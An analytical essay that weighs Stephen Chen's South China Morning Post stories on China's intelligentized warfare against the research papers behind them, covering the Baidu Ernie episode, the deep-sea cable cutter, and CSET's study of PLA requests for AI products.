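# What Stephen Chen's reporting shows about China's plans for intelligentized warfare

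## Who is Stephen Chen, and what is intelligentized warfare?

Stephen Chen is the science news editor of the South China Morning Post, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. He joined the paper in 2006 and writes about Chinese research, much of which has military uses. Many of his stories relate to what Chinese strategists call intelligentized warfare, in which artificial intelligence (AI) and related technologies shape how forces sense, decide and fight. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are preparing for this kind of warfare. The Communist Party commands the PLA through the Party's Central Military Commission.

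### From journal paper to news story

The newspaper credits Chen with exclusive stories, "some highly controversial or shrouded in secrecy", in its author feed (Chen, 2026), though he usually draws on less secret material than that suggests. In January 2026 he reported, from a peer-reviewed study, that a Chinese military drone hovering 10 meters up had fired 20 single shots from a standard infantry rifle at a human-sized target 100 meters away and hit it every time. In November 2025 he covered a simulation in which Chinese researchers tested large-scale jamming of Starlink, the American satellite internet network. In December 2025 he covered a flight test at Northwestern Polytechnical University in which one drone found, tracked and docked with another to refuel, under a headline about reaching the "US homeland".

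A single-paper report is a news story whose main or only source is one research paper. Such reports are valuable to foreign readers because many of them will probably never encounter the paper any other way. Bresnick (2024) counted thousands of Chinese commentaries, reports and articles on AI in war in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Most are in Chinese, and English-speaking experts generally don't study them enough.

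The paper's authors may not be soldiers, though. Of the 59 articles that Bresnick studied most closely, PLA affiliates wrote 20, people in the defense industry 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. Most of the remaining 11 listed no affiliation. Bresnick warned that even the PLA authors may not know about the military's latest work or have permission to discuss it.

Chen's choice of topics isn't a representative sample of Chinese military research either. In the same months, he wrote about a gold deposit in Xinjiang, AI that helps plan a railway tunnel, and a loofah-inspired way to hide jets from radar. Editors pick stories that will interest readers, so they are more likely to cover a drone with a rifle than a paper on spare parts.

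### The three stages of PLA modernization

Chinese defense writers divide the PLA's modernization into mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, defines the three terms. Mechanization means acquiring modern weapons, in numbers and quality to match other major militaries. Informatization means adding information technology so that the weapons yield data and connect with one another. A force that has done both produces more information than its staff can handle. Intelligentization means using AI to manage that information and automate parts of the weapon systems, so that the force can decide and act faster.

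The stages overlap. Xi Jinping, who heads both the Party and the Central Military Commission, told the 19th Party Congress in 2017 that the PLA should achieve basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020. Bresnick notes that Xi also urged the PLA to speed up intelligentization in the same speech.

*Multi-Domain Operations in System-Centric Warfare* (Kim, 2026) traces informatization to the early 1990s, when PLA strategists concluded that the American advantage came less from any one aircraft or missile than from the links between forces, such as satellites, shared data and integrated command. Intelligentization entered official documents more quickly. After the 2017 speech, the government noted the trend in its 2019 defense white paper, then used the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–2025) to order faster "integrated development" of all three stages. Japan's National Institute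 for Defense Studies (NIDS) also dates the proposal of "intelligentized warfare" as a concept to 2019. Part of the appeal is the chance to overtake competitors. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to do so.

China's legislature adopted the current five-year plan, for 2026–2030, in March 2026, according to *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, Nishanth P's report for the defense publisher Janes. The plan keeps the earlier instruction about the three stages. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the planners also promise to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces and counter-capabilities", and to make more use of data in building "an intelligent military system". Tang found in *New Five-Year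 Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* that these items had not appeared in any earlier five-year plan since Xi came to power.

Xi returned to the subject on July 30, 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's leadership body. According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". The word "gradually" implies that the PLA does not yet have such a system.

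### System destruction and multi-domain precision warfare

AI's role in these plans comes from two operational concepts, or general ideas of how to fight. Kim explains system destruction warfare as a theory about what to attack. A military like the United States' depends on a network of sensors, communications and command posts. If an enemy wrecks that network, the ships and aircraft can no longer coordinate, even if most of them survive. Multi-domain precision warfare, which the PLA set out in 2021, is the method for attacking the network at scale. It uses cyberattacks, electronic warfare, space operations, drones and long-range missiles to strike the network's weak points in a planned sequence.

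Suppose an American warship defends itself using a distant aircraft's radar, a satellite link that carries the radar picture, and a command post that assigns the shots. Under system destruction warfare, the satellite link may be a better target than the ship, because without it the ship, the aircraft and the command post can no longer work together. AI is meant to help by sifting large amounts of data on the enemy network to find the connection whose loss would do the most harm. The next step is multi-domain precision warfare, in which software merges satellite images, radio intercepts and other sensor data to locate the ground station behind the link. The software then suggests an order of attack, such as jamming the station, breaking into its computers and then hitting it with a missile. The aim is to finish before the defenders can reroute their traffic. Software that suggests actions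 but leaves the choice to a commander is called a decision support system. It is harder to say how much choice PLA writers want to leave to the commander.

The line between the two concepts is less clear than this example suggests. Osborn's *China's New Multi-Domain Precision Warfare Operational Concept Completely Mirrors US Strategy* quotes the Pentagon's definition of multi-domain precision warfare, which includes both finding the weak points and striking them.

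That definition recurs in other coverage. In SOFREP's *Army Identifies China's Emerging Precision Attack Strategy*, a US Army intelligence office offers almost the same sentence. C4ISRNET's *China developing own version of JADC2 to counter US* (2023) covered the Pentagon report and added the view of US officials that China wants to counter the Pentagon's own project for linking its forces. The South China Morning Post's *US military urged to act faster on interlinked warfare system*, which Chen did not write, then cited C4ISRNET, so a Hong Kong newspaper was relying on an American trade site to describe a Chinese concept. This doesn't make the definition wrong, but the four articles amount to little more than one source.

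### Policy, textbooks and opinions

The Strategist's *China military watch* describes how PLA doctrine is developed from the top down. The Party supplies a general theory of war, which the Central Military Commission turns into strategic principles. The Commission and the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences then work out the operational concepts and doctrine that guide how the PLA fights. Articles in the PLA's official media contribute to the process at a lower level.

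Five-year plans and Xi's speeches are official policy. They carry the most authority but give the least detail. An instruction to build intelligent forces, for example, doesn't specify what those forces should do in battle.

Teaching texts give more detail but have less authority. Foreign analysts tend to use the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, from the PLA's National Defense University. In a short commentary, *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) calls the book a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. That description gives a university's book something like the weight of an order from the Central Military Commission, when the book is good evidence of what the PLA teaches its officers but weaker evidence of what the PLA has decided.

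Officers also write under their own names. Major General Zeng Haiqing, of a provincial military district, has written that intelligent combat systems can enable "instant kills". Wang and colleagues collected this and many similar passages. Foreign reporters sometimes present articles like this as policy. In February 2026, The Washington Times (2026) described "an internal Chinese military report" on the future of air war. The text was a signed article by Chai Shan, a military author, that the PLA's newspaper had printed the previous September.

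The US Air Force think tank that translated Chai's article saw in it "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". That reading has some merit, since the editors of the Commission's official publication are unlikely to print views that contradict official thinking. But permission to publish an idea is far from adoption of it. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, drew on the same kind of writing, including one author's forecast that Star Wars will "become a reality", and called such writing useful but "not authoritative". An engineering paper, the usual basis of a Chen story, is even less authoritative. It may show that somebody built or simulated something, but it cannot show on its own that the PLA has chosen to fight that way.

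Bresnick wrote in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on the concepts of intelligentized warfare, or on precisely how AI fits into them, and that the definitions remained "purposefully vague". Chinese researchers have written their own definitions. One that the Hudson Institute quotes covers land, sea, air, space, the electromagnetic spectrum, cyberspace and a "cognitive" arena, which roughly means the enemy's perceptions and judgment.

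Bresnick's statement appears to still hold in late 2026. The closest thing to a change is the Regulations on Military Theory Work, in force since March 1, 2026. The PLA has not released the full text, so Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, pieced together the content from official announcements and PLA newspaper articles. The regulations require researchers to study the "winning mechanisms" of informatized and intelligentized warfare, and PLA departments to commission, supervise and evaluate their work. This suggests that the PLA does not yet have a settled theory of intelligentized warfare, though it may have classified guidance that outsiders don't know about.

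### Military-civil fusion

Much of the AI that the PLA wants is in civilian hands. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian firms, universities and technology for defense, and vice versa. Tang describes "spin-on," which brings civilian technology into the military, and "spin-off," which takes military technology to civilian markets. In 2017, Xi's government created a commission to run the policy. Companies, universities, state-owned arms makers and local governments all take part. Spin-on matters more for AI because, as Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) points out, AI has spread rapidly through China's civilian economy.

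The term "military-civil fusion" has become less prominent than the policy. The relevant chapter of the current five-year plan is titled "Integrated National Strategies and Strategic Capabilities", but Tang still treats it as the military-civil fusion chapter. In it, planners call for joint planning, shared resources, compatible military and civilian standards, and a better channel for the PLA to adopt advanced civilian technology.

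Analysts disagree about how much choice a firm has. American officials tend to describe a directed national effort. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes a "whole-of-nation mobilization effort" against the United States, which Beijing terms "national total war". Mayer similarly argues that because fusion exists, the PLA will likely absorb civilian systems such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer written prompts. On this view, a civilian laboratory is a military asset even if its staff have no direct contact with the military.

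In Tang's account, the policy works quite differently in practice. Civilian firms often want military work but cannot get into the defense supply chain. In 2019 the PLA's newspaper complained that civilian participation was slow, or even stalling, in some regions. Six years later officials were still adjusting the procedures for certifying suppliers. The current plan offers "green channels", or fast-track routes for civilian technology, which Tang takes as a sign that the ordinary routes still do not work well. If the state could simply order its AI firms to serve the military, it would have less reason to keep making it easier for them to take part.

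In EUCLERA's translation, the plan's language on infrastructure reads like a requirement. All major facilities must "meet national defense requirements", and the government also wants stronger powers to mobilize the country for war. The language on frontier technology reads like an invitation. For AI firms in peacetime, then, Tang's picture of an open invitation and a narrow entrance fits the evidence better, though a firm may still find it awkward to decline an invitation from a one-party state. A record of companies that turned the PLA down, and what happened to them afterward, would do more to settle the question than another policy document.

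## Do the news reports match the research papers behind them?

A company can be harmed by military-civil fusion without accepting any military work. On Friday, January 12, 2024, Chen's newspaper reported that a PLA laboratory had linked its military AI to Ernie, a large language model made by the Chinese search company Baidu. The following Monday, Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in Hong Kong, their biggest drop since 2022, and the company lost about HK$36 billion in value. Investors feared that the United States would sanction Baidu as it had sanctioned the telecommunications company Huawei, according to an Associated Press story in The Week, *Tech firm Baidu denies report that its Ernie AI chatbot is linked* (2024). The newspaper's report was based on a seven-page paper in a Chinese journal, *Command Control & Simulation*.

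### A PLA laboratory and Baidu's Ernie

The amended version of the South China Morning Post's *China's military lab AI connects to commercial large language models* describes a military AI that turns sensor data and frontline reports into words or pictures, sends them to Baidu's Ernie and iFlyTek's Spark, and then writes its own follow-up questions. It describes the process as "completely free of human involvement". The original version also said that the laboratory had "forged a physical link" between its AI and the commercial models. This was the most serious claim for Baidu because it implied that the company had cooperated.

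*Research on situation awareness agent based on large models* (2024), by Sun, Liao and colleagues at the PLA's Information Engineering University, describes something much less advanced. It proposes a design for a "situation awareness agent", software that would read the state of a battlefield and predict what comes next. The design has parts for memory, planning, execution and evaluation. A large language model could serve as the long-term memory, since it already holds much general knowledge that a well-written prompt can draw out.

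In *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, Zichen Wang, who runs the Pekingnology newsletter, compared the news report with the paper. He has worked for the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, and before that for Xinhua, the state news agency. He found that the paper's "experiments" consisted of three prompts and their answers. First the researchers gave Ernie a list of Libyan missile brigades and American aircraft and asked how the Americans would attack. Then they asked how Libya should respond if it learned of the plan. Ernie's suggestions included moving air defenses to likely targets such as Tripoli and Benghazi. Finally they showed Spark a map from the 1991 Gulf War and asked where each allied formation would go next.

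| Claim in the newspaper | What the paper contains | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory has an experimental military AI | A proposed design | Still there |
| The AI has a "physical link" to Ernie | Ordinary prompts and answers | Changed to say that the laboratory "tested" its AI on Ernie |
| No human takes part | Prompts that the researchers wrote themselves | Still there |
| The test simulated an American invasion of Libya in 2011 | An American attack on Libya in 1986 | Still there |
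| The military AI drew a detailed map | A map of a past battle, which the researchers turned into an image | Still there |

The newspaper could have noticed that the date was wrong from the aircraft in the prompt, which include the F-111F, a bomber the US Air Force retired in 1996.

The claim about human involvement comes from the word *quanzidong*, which Sun and colleagues used to define the kind of forecasting they wanted machines to do. The word normally means "fully automatic", so the newspaper's English was close, though Zichen Wang called it a mistranslation. The newspaper's mistake was to treat the researchers' aim as a result. In the test they ran, people wrote the prompts and fed Ernie's first answer back to it.

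It was also a weak test of Ernie. Yuxuan Jia, a colleague of Zichen Wang's, pointed out in the same Pekingnology post that Ernie's training data may have included the 1986 attack, in which case it was reproducing what happened rather than predicting it. The researchers also told Ernie to assume that the Americans would destroy the air defenses first and then launch a mass attack on the main targets, which is roughly what Ernie then predicted. The newspaper reported that the models "successfully predicted the next move of the US military", but the researchers judged Ernie's answers too general to help a commander prepare for the different ways a battle might go.

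Zichen Wang's conclusion that there was no military AI is right about this paper but may be wrong about the team. Sun and some of the same colleagues had written other papers on software agents for wargames, so they may well have had a working system of some kind, though the three prompts didn't require one.

The day after the story appeared, Baidu denied any partnership with the university. The company said that if the researchers had used Ernie, they would have used the public version. It repeated the denial on Monday evening, according to TechNode's *Baidu denies report of partnership with Chinese military organizations* (2024). By then the newspaper had removed its reference to a "physical link", at first without explanation, according to OODA Loop's *Baidu sinks most since 2022 despite denying links to PLA AI*. It later added a note that there was "no dedicated line between the two".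 Zichen Wang wrote in 2024 that the newspaper flagged the change at 6:04 p.m. on Monday, but a year later he placed the correction on Tuesday, after his own critique had come out.

On Tuesday Baidu's shares regained as much as 4.3%. Citigroup analysts thought investors might have overreacted, but one fund manager told Bloomberg that "the doubt has already been cast" (*Baidu Recoups Some Losses After Denying Report on PLA AI Links*, 2024).

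The newspaper's original story gave readers some warning by reporting that the work was preliminary, that Ernie's forecasts were sometimes vague, and that the researchers hadn't explained how the two systems were linked. The story was also right that PLA researchers had tried commercial models on military problems. *Artificial Eyes*, a report by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, later concluded from other evidence that the PLA had "very likely" adapted such models for intelligence work.

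### Nine science stories

Zichen Wang returned to the subject in 2025 with Pekingnology's *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post*, a review of nine of the newspaper's stories from the previous year. He uploaded the Chinese papers so that readers could check his claims, and said that nobody had paid for or requested the review. He started with a story that had just spread around the world, about a device for cutting undersea cables, and chose eight more to illustrate "a troubling pattern". Because he chose the stories to illustrate a pattern, they can't be used to estimate how often the newspaper gets science wrong. That would require checking a random sample of its stories.

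Some of the errors were large. In a story about detecting the American F-22 stealth fighter, the newspaper named the aircraft 21 times, but Zichen Wang couldn't find the name in the research paper, which reported computer simulations of a method for allocating radar power. Another story was about using Starlink signals to spot stealth aircraft. The researchers had been trying to detect small, slow drones, and in their simulation the method worked up to 77.2 meters horizontally from the line between satellite and receiver, for a drone flying at 100 meters. A third story raised the possibility that a giant whirlpool had caught an American submarine. The newspaper wrote that Chinese scientists had surveyed the whirlpool "around the same time", but they had finished 11 days before the submarine's accident.

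He was less critical of a story on quantum computing and encryption, which he thought was mainly oversold. The newspaper had already conceded a mistake in another story, on underwater communication. It had credited Huawei with a widely used coding technique, and later rewrote the headline and opening.

The review names no reporters, although Zichen Wang wrote that the stories "predominantly bear the bylines of a tiny group". Chen's byline is on the story about an Nvidia chip, so that story can fairly be attributed to him. The Baidu story and the other eight are best attributed to the newspaper. Neither Chen nor the newspaper appears to have responded publicly to the review.

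In *Tech war*, Chen reported that Chinese researchers had "installed" a cheap Nvidia computer module in a hypersonic aircraft capable of flying at more than seven times the speed of sound. The aircraft's engine is a scramjet, which burns fuel in air moving through it at supersonic speed. A controller that could calculate the flow inside the engine quickly enough could adjust the fuel in flight. Calculating the flow takes a lot of computing, even with a simplified model that tracks changes only along the engine's length. The researchers split up the calculation so that the module's graphics processor could work on many parts at once.

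The researchers tested the method on an embedded controller, without an aircraft. According to the abstract that Pekingnology reproduced, the new method was more than 6.7 times as fast, and no run took longer than 25 milliseconds. Chen wrote that the same calculations had previously taken "seconds". At 6.7 times the new method's longest run, they would have taken closer to 170 milliseconds, unless Chen was drawing on another comparison in the body of the paper. The researchers cautioned that they had modeled only the combustion chamber. Before anyone could use the method on a hypersonic vehicle, they would need to model the air intake and correct for shock waves, among other things. Chen reported this limitation in the 17th paragraph of his article.

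The work in this story involves little AI. Nvidia sells the module for AI work, but the researchers used it to speed up fluid dynamics calculations. We can still learn something from the story about China's interest in hypersonic engines and in cheap American hardware that export controls don't cover, but very little about intelligentized warfare.

The AI label fits the water cannon story better. The newspaper reported that a research institute in Wuhan had built the world's first "smart" water cannon, "controlled by artificial intelligence", and that it could change the game in the South China Sea. The researchers wanted to stop the jet from missing when a ship rolls in the waves. Motion sensors measure the cannon's movement, and software predicts the next movement and compensates for it. A camera tracks where the water lands, and a second program uses the error to correct the aim. This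 reduced the error by more than 33%. Zichen Wang judged from the photograph in the paper that the team had tested the cannon on the ground beside what looked like a small river.

He asked in Pekingnology whether a camera and an algorithm now count as AI. They might, because the system corrects the jet using back propagation, the standard way to train a neural network, so the label is generous but defensible. It matters more whether the cannon can "automatically identify targets", as the newspaper wrote, because a machine that aims well at a target someone else has picked is much less autonomous than one that picks its own. The abstract describes only how the system steadies and corrects the jet, though the newspaper may have found the claim in the body of the paper. SOFX, a military news site, repeated the "world's first" label to American readers in *China develops world’s first AI-enabled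 water cannon for maritime use*.

### Are the papers meant as signals?

Some foreign analysts think the inaccuracies matter less than the fact that the papers were published. They believe the Chinese state allows such papers to be published because it wants its rivals to read them. If so, even a weak experiment could reveal something about China's intentions.

The most careful version of this argument is *The Humble Brag*, an analysis published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defense think tank in London. Edward Black, a naval commander, and Sidharth Kaushal, a researcher on sea power, examined the newspaper's January 4, 2025 story about a simulation in which ten American anti-ship missiles sank a Chinese destroyer. The Chinese side jammed the missiles' radar and satellite navigation, but the missiles still found the ship with their heat sensors. Black and Kaushal asked why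 China would advertise a defeat.

They noticed that some details of the defeat made the Chinese military look good. The missile detects a ship's own emissions instead of sending out radar pulses, so a defender has trouble knowing where to point a jammer. If the jamming worked, the Chinese ship must have located a stealthy missile very accurately, perhaps well enough to shoot it down. The researchers also seemed to know details of the missile's flight that the United States keeps secret. Publishing losses may make a military look more honest with itself, and so more dangerous, than one whose exercises always end in victory.

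Black and Kaushal's evidence for official involvement is that the simulation came from an institute of a state-owned electronics company that supplies the PLA. Its researchers presumably hold security clearances, so they would have needed at least the state's approval to talk to the newspaper. That's plausible, but a censor who approves a paper may only have checked it for secrets. Black and Kaushal also gave a more ordinary explanation, published by RUSI, that the institute was advertising its electronic warfare work within China and leaving the heat sensors to others.

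Another problem is that they worked largely from the newspaper's account. The report that the ship jammed the "radar" of a missile that only receives signals could hint at a secret capability, or it could be a mistake by the newspaper or the people who ran the simulation. Given the Libya date and the F-22s, the possibility of a mistake deserves at least as much weight. If the newspaper took its quotations from the paper, as it did in the Baidu story, there may have been no interviews to approve.

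The newspaper's report on a deep-sea cable cutter has also been read as signaling. On March 22, 2025, it announced that China had "unveiled" a device that could cut armored cables at depths of 4,000 meters and "reset the world order". Cynthia Mehboob, who researches undersea cables, objected in the Lowy Institute's *Cutting through narrative* that cables at that depth usually have no armor and are about as thick as a garden hose. She reasoned that if the device solved no real problem, its purpose was probably "strategic communication". She described its release, first in a Chinese journal and then in the newspaper, as "carefully orchestrated". The German broadcaster DW has carried a similar view, that news of other Chinese military research is meant to convince the public of China's superiority.

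Zichen Wang replied in Pekingnology that this was a strange way to send a message. A government that wanted to frighten Guam had faster options. The paper came out on February 24 in *Mechanical Engineer*, a minor journal from the northern province of Heilongjiang that charges its authors and promises a decision within five working days. Foreigners could read it only by searching in Chinese on a subscription database. The newspaper found it almost a month later.

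The signaling theory is hard to disprove if famous papers count as evidence for it and obscure ones do too, on the grounds that Beijing can deny a message that a newspaper happened to discover. The Baidu paper also fits the theory poorly. While the story was moving markets, people in Hong Kong and Taiwan got an error page when they tried to open the paper, although readers in mainland China could still see it, as OODA Loop noted. That may have been a technical fault, but a state seeking foreign readers would probably have kept the paper available to them. The journal did not withdraw the paper, which appeared in a regular issue that April, according to a library record for Sun and colleagues.

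Officials probably approved the missile simulation, and it may have been a deliberate signal. A few engineers' need for a publication is enough to explain the cable cutter. Evidence that an institute or an official had approached the newspaper would change this assessment, but none of the analysts who favor the signaling view has produced any.

### From a water tank to a Washington think tank

The cable cutter also shows how a claim can grow between an experiment and a foreign analysis. In a small experiment, engineers attached a cutter, which weighed about 5 kilograms in water, to an electric arm, lowered it into a tank, and cut through an armored cable 60 millimeters thick.

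The engineers were the first to exaggerate, writing that the tank test had "verified" a deep-sea device, as Pekingnology pointed out. Researchers have reasons to make their work sound useful, and a military use is easy to claim. In another of the nine cases, a team based mainly at a textile school wrote that a knitted fabric had "broad application prospects in military, aerospace and other fields". Papers can also omit details. Sun's team published only parts of its prompts to Ernie, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. Secrecy can lead a military author to understate what the PLA has.

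The news reports tend to leave out the test conditions and introduce a rival country. The newspaper's description of the pressure at 4,000 meters suggested that the cable cutter had already worked at that depth. The newspaper mentioned the stated purpose, salvage and seabed mining, then moved on to the cables around Guam. It also attributed the engineers' work to "China" and "Beijing", which made a journal article sound like a government announcement.

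Other outlets then repeated the story without going back to the paper. On the day the story appeared, Bloomberg reported that China had "revealed for the first time" that it had such a device. gCaptain carried the Bloomberg report as *China Discloses Powerful Deep-Sea Cable Cutter, SCMP Reports* (2025), a headline that named the source. In the Nvidia case, Shephard Media reported in *China turns to US-made AI chips to boost hypersonic weapon performance* that the team "said in its paper" that it had placed the module. A reader would reasonably take this as confirmation of Chen's story, but it was probably the same claim repeated.

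Later analyses of the cable cutter add motives and sometimes change the equipment. The Diplomat's *China’s New Deep-Sea Cutting Tool Exposes Vulnerability of Undersea Cables* (2025) suggested that China might be sending "a message of intent". *China’s Underwater Power Play*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the 5-kilogram tool as a "ship" that could cut cables at 4,000 meters. Mehboob had written that Beijing was "potentially" seeking to deter its rivals, but in Asia Times her argument became that the announcement was part of "a carefully orchestrated propaganda campaign". Chik, another reporter at the newspaper that first covered the device, later cited "China's deep-sea cable cutter" as an example of new seabed technology.

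Foreign analysts who know the field can also restore details that the earlier steps removed. Mehboob's point about unarmored cables, which came from the industry, was missing from the newspaper's story. Tim Stronge, research chief at the telecommunications data firm TeleGeography, made the same point and then checked whether the capability was new. In *One Patent to Rule Them All*, Stronge (2025) wrote that repair ships already cut and lift damaged cables with a hook called a grapnel, and that one supplier advertises a model that works at 9,000 meters.

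## Which military uses of AI does China appear to favor?

A single story about a cable cutter can't show what the PLA wants most, but several months of Chen's stories might, if his choice of topics follows the military's priorities. One way to check is to count the stories on each topic and compare the totals with the products the PLA has asked companies to supply.

### Fifty stories by Stephen Chen

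In April 2026, Chen's author feed held 50 items, dated from July 27, 2025, to April 5, 2026. Judging by their headlines and opening lines, 30 are clearly about military technology and 14 are about civilian subjects. The other six could be either.

| Subject | Stories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI in a military system | 4 | A system for hunting submarines |
| Uncrewed military craft | 6 | A jet drone that takes off vertically from a warship |
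| Radar, jamming, stealth and microwave weapons | 9 | A pocket of calm inside a jammed area |
| Hypersonic weapons and their data links | 4 | A small missile fired from a naval gun |
| Other military subjects | 7 | An artillery barrel that lasts twice as long |
| Possibly military | 6 | A launcher for clearing space debris |
| Civil | 14 | A thorium reactor |

Ten of the 30 military stories feature AI or uncrewed craft, and those ten make up a fifth of the whole feed. The true number may be a little higher, since a story can mention AI further down. Chen covered radar, jamming and related subjects about as often as AI and uncrewed craft combined.

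Three of the ten stories report flight tests. In one, from December 2025, two drones docked for refueling without human help. Chen wrote that it might be the first such test China has openly reported, and he did not identify either aircraft. The headline about the US homeland refers to a possible later use by a drone swarm, but no swarm took part in the test. A swarm crossing the Pacific would need tankers that could fly much of the way with it. The test shows progress in autonomous flying, but not in choosing what to attack.

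Another flight test, in September 2025, compared a conventional radar with an AI-enhanced one under heavy jamming. The conventional radar lost its target for about a quarter of the engagement, while the AI-enhanced one tracked it almost perfectly. Chen noted that the researchers had released only limited data. One good result against one set of jammers does not support the headline's claim that the radar "cannot be jammed". The third flight test was of the drone with the rifle.

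The remaining stories rest on weaker evidence or describe equipment without reporting a test. Chen reported that AI could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%, citing a paper led by Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute. No such battle has taken place, so the figure must come from a model. A layered defense of warships against thousands of drones is still a plan. Researchers who want to jam an enemy without jamming their own side had tested their idea only in computer simulations, as had those who studied the jamming of Starlink. China has already paraded underwater drones nearly 20 meters long. In the newest item in the feed, Chen reported that a lead scientist denied such drones are aimed at the American West Coast.

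In May 2026, Chen's article *‘New form of war’* covered a paper on AI in electronic warfare from *Command Control & Simulation*, the journal that published the Baidu paper. Li Fukai, a senior engineer at the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology, and his colleagues argued that China could combine AI with the physics of radio waves to make its radars and communications faster and harder to jam. They proposed using AI to choose radio frequencies, among other things. Long-range radio signals can bounce off the upper atmosphere, and the frequencies that get through change with the sun's activity. An AI that forecast the best frequencies hours ahead could keep Chinese units in contact during a solar storm or an electronic attack. Chen introduced this as an argument about what AI could do, and the opening of his article cites no simulation, laboratory result or field trial.

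### What the PLA asks companies to supply

A request for proposal is a public notice in which a buyer asks suppliers to bid for a described product. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a large language model to find these in a larger set of procurement documents, translated them with the model, and read a large subset themselves. They defined "AI-related" broadly, to include data collection and hardware that might one day run AI.

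A request is better evidence than a journal paper of what the PLA wants, because someone in the military has decided to spend money on what it describes. But a request doesn't show that a supplier delivered anything or that soldiers use the result. Probasco and colleagues did not try to measure adoption.

Decision support systems are a major theme of the PLA's requests. It asked for software that would read news, social media and business data to predict unrest or political tension abroad, and for software to help find and track targets. It also asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Many militaries want such tools, but the PLA may have the added reason that its leaders don't fully trust their own officers' judgment.

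The PLA also wants to monitor the sea, especially below the surface. A navy has to know what the ocean normally sounds like to notice a quiet submarine, and sound travels differently as temperature and salinity change. The PLA therefore asked for projects to record normal underwater noise, map salinity and predict temperature at depth. It also asked for AI to recognize objects in sonar data and help torpedoes home in on their targets. This work addresses a known weakness, since American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones.

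The PLA asked for algorithms to calculate a satellite's orbit, detect changes in it, and interfere with the satellite's signals. The evidence here is less clear because many of the space requests were short, and the "algorithm" in some may be ordinary orbital mechanics. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor detects.

Some of the most specific requests were for deepfakes. One described a "fake sample library" built from video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, which an operator could use to replace people's faces in a video. Another was for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet. The PLA also wanted software to detect other people's deepfakes.

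The surveillance requests mostly concern the PLA's own bases. One buyer wanted more than 1,000 cameras and 250 drones, and another wanted enough storage for five million faces. Some requests were for tools to search phones and social media accounts for signs of gambling. Probasco and colleagues couldn't tell whether the people to be watched were soldiers, civilians or both, though militaries commonly worry that gambling debts put secrets at risk.

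Most of the budgets were small, and the deadlines were often only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this to mean that the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply and expects some to fail. They found no requests for major weapons systems. The PLA presumably buys those through other channels, so we can't judge how much it values hypersonic missiles from their absence in these documents.

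Probasco and colleagues didn't count the requests by use, because many were too vague or covered several tasks, so we can't say whether the PLA asks for sonar software more often than for deepfakes. They also left most robots and autonomous vehicles for later work, so their findings can't confirm or refute the emphasis on drones in Chen's feed. Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps, since the requests are no longer online and the study omits references to individual documents.

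### Where the stories and the requests agree

Submarine hunting, the contest over satellites and electronic warfare appear in both Chen's stories and the PLA requests that CSET studied. In electronic warfare, the PLA asked for a library of algorithms for jamming communications and for other algorithms to resist jamming. These matches are some evidence of what China favors, because Chen and CSET started from different documents. The stories also came later than the requests, which suggests that the interests lasted beyond 2024.

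Chen's 50 headlines also leave out deepfakes, translation, base security and the upkeep of computer networks, all of which the PLA asked for. Low news value can explain most of these omissions.

Deepfakes would make an excellent story, so their absence from Chen's military headlines probably reflects his sources. He works largely from science and engineering journals, where researchers describe radars and airframes, while buyers have to describe the deepfake systems they want in tenders. Large language models are missing from his military headlines too, although the PLA was already asking for DeepSeek's models in the requests that CSET collected. A reader who followed only Chen would get a fair idea of the PLA's interest in sensing and jamming, but would probably underestimate how much of its AI is meant for handling text, images and data.

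### Larger collections of papers

In 2026, two news organizations published reports that each covered more than a single paper. Baptista (2026) reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents for the Reuters report *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*. Many described distillation, which means training a small AI model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model can run on modest equipment without a connection to the company that made the large one, which suits a military with closed networks.

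Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organization, had analyzed more than 60 of the papers. Reuters checked them and added about two dozen cases of its own. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a longer copy of the story, describes a 2025 paper by researchers in PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyberwarfare unit. They said they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize software code and then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. Reuters called the code sensitive. But the researchers trained their own model because they considered outside ones unsuitable for classified material, so it isn't clear what they were willing to send to OpenAI.

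At the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, another team used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write artificial training examples for software that monitors social media. Cheung argued that Chinese military scientists are capturing the reasoning of Western models, which is harder to copy than their answers. In the two examples that name an American model, however, researchers used it for simpler work, producing summaries and training examples. Both models were well behind the best American ones by the time Reuters published its review.

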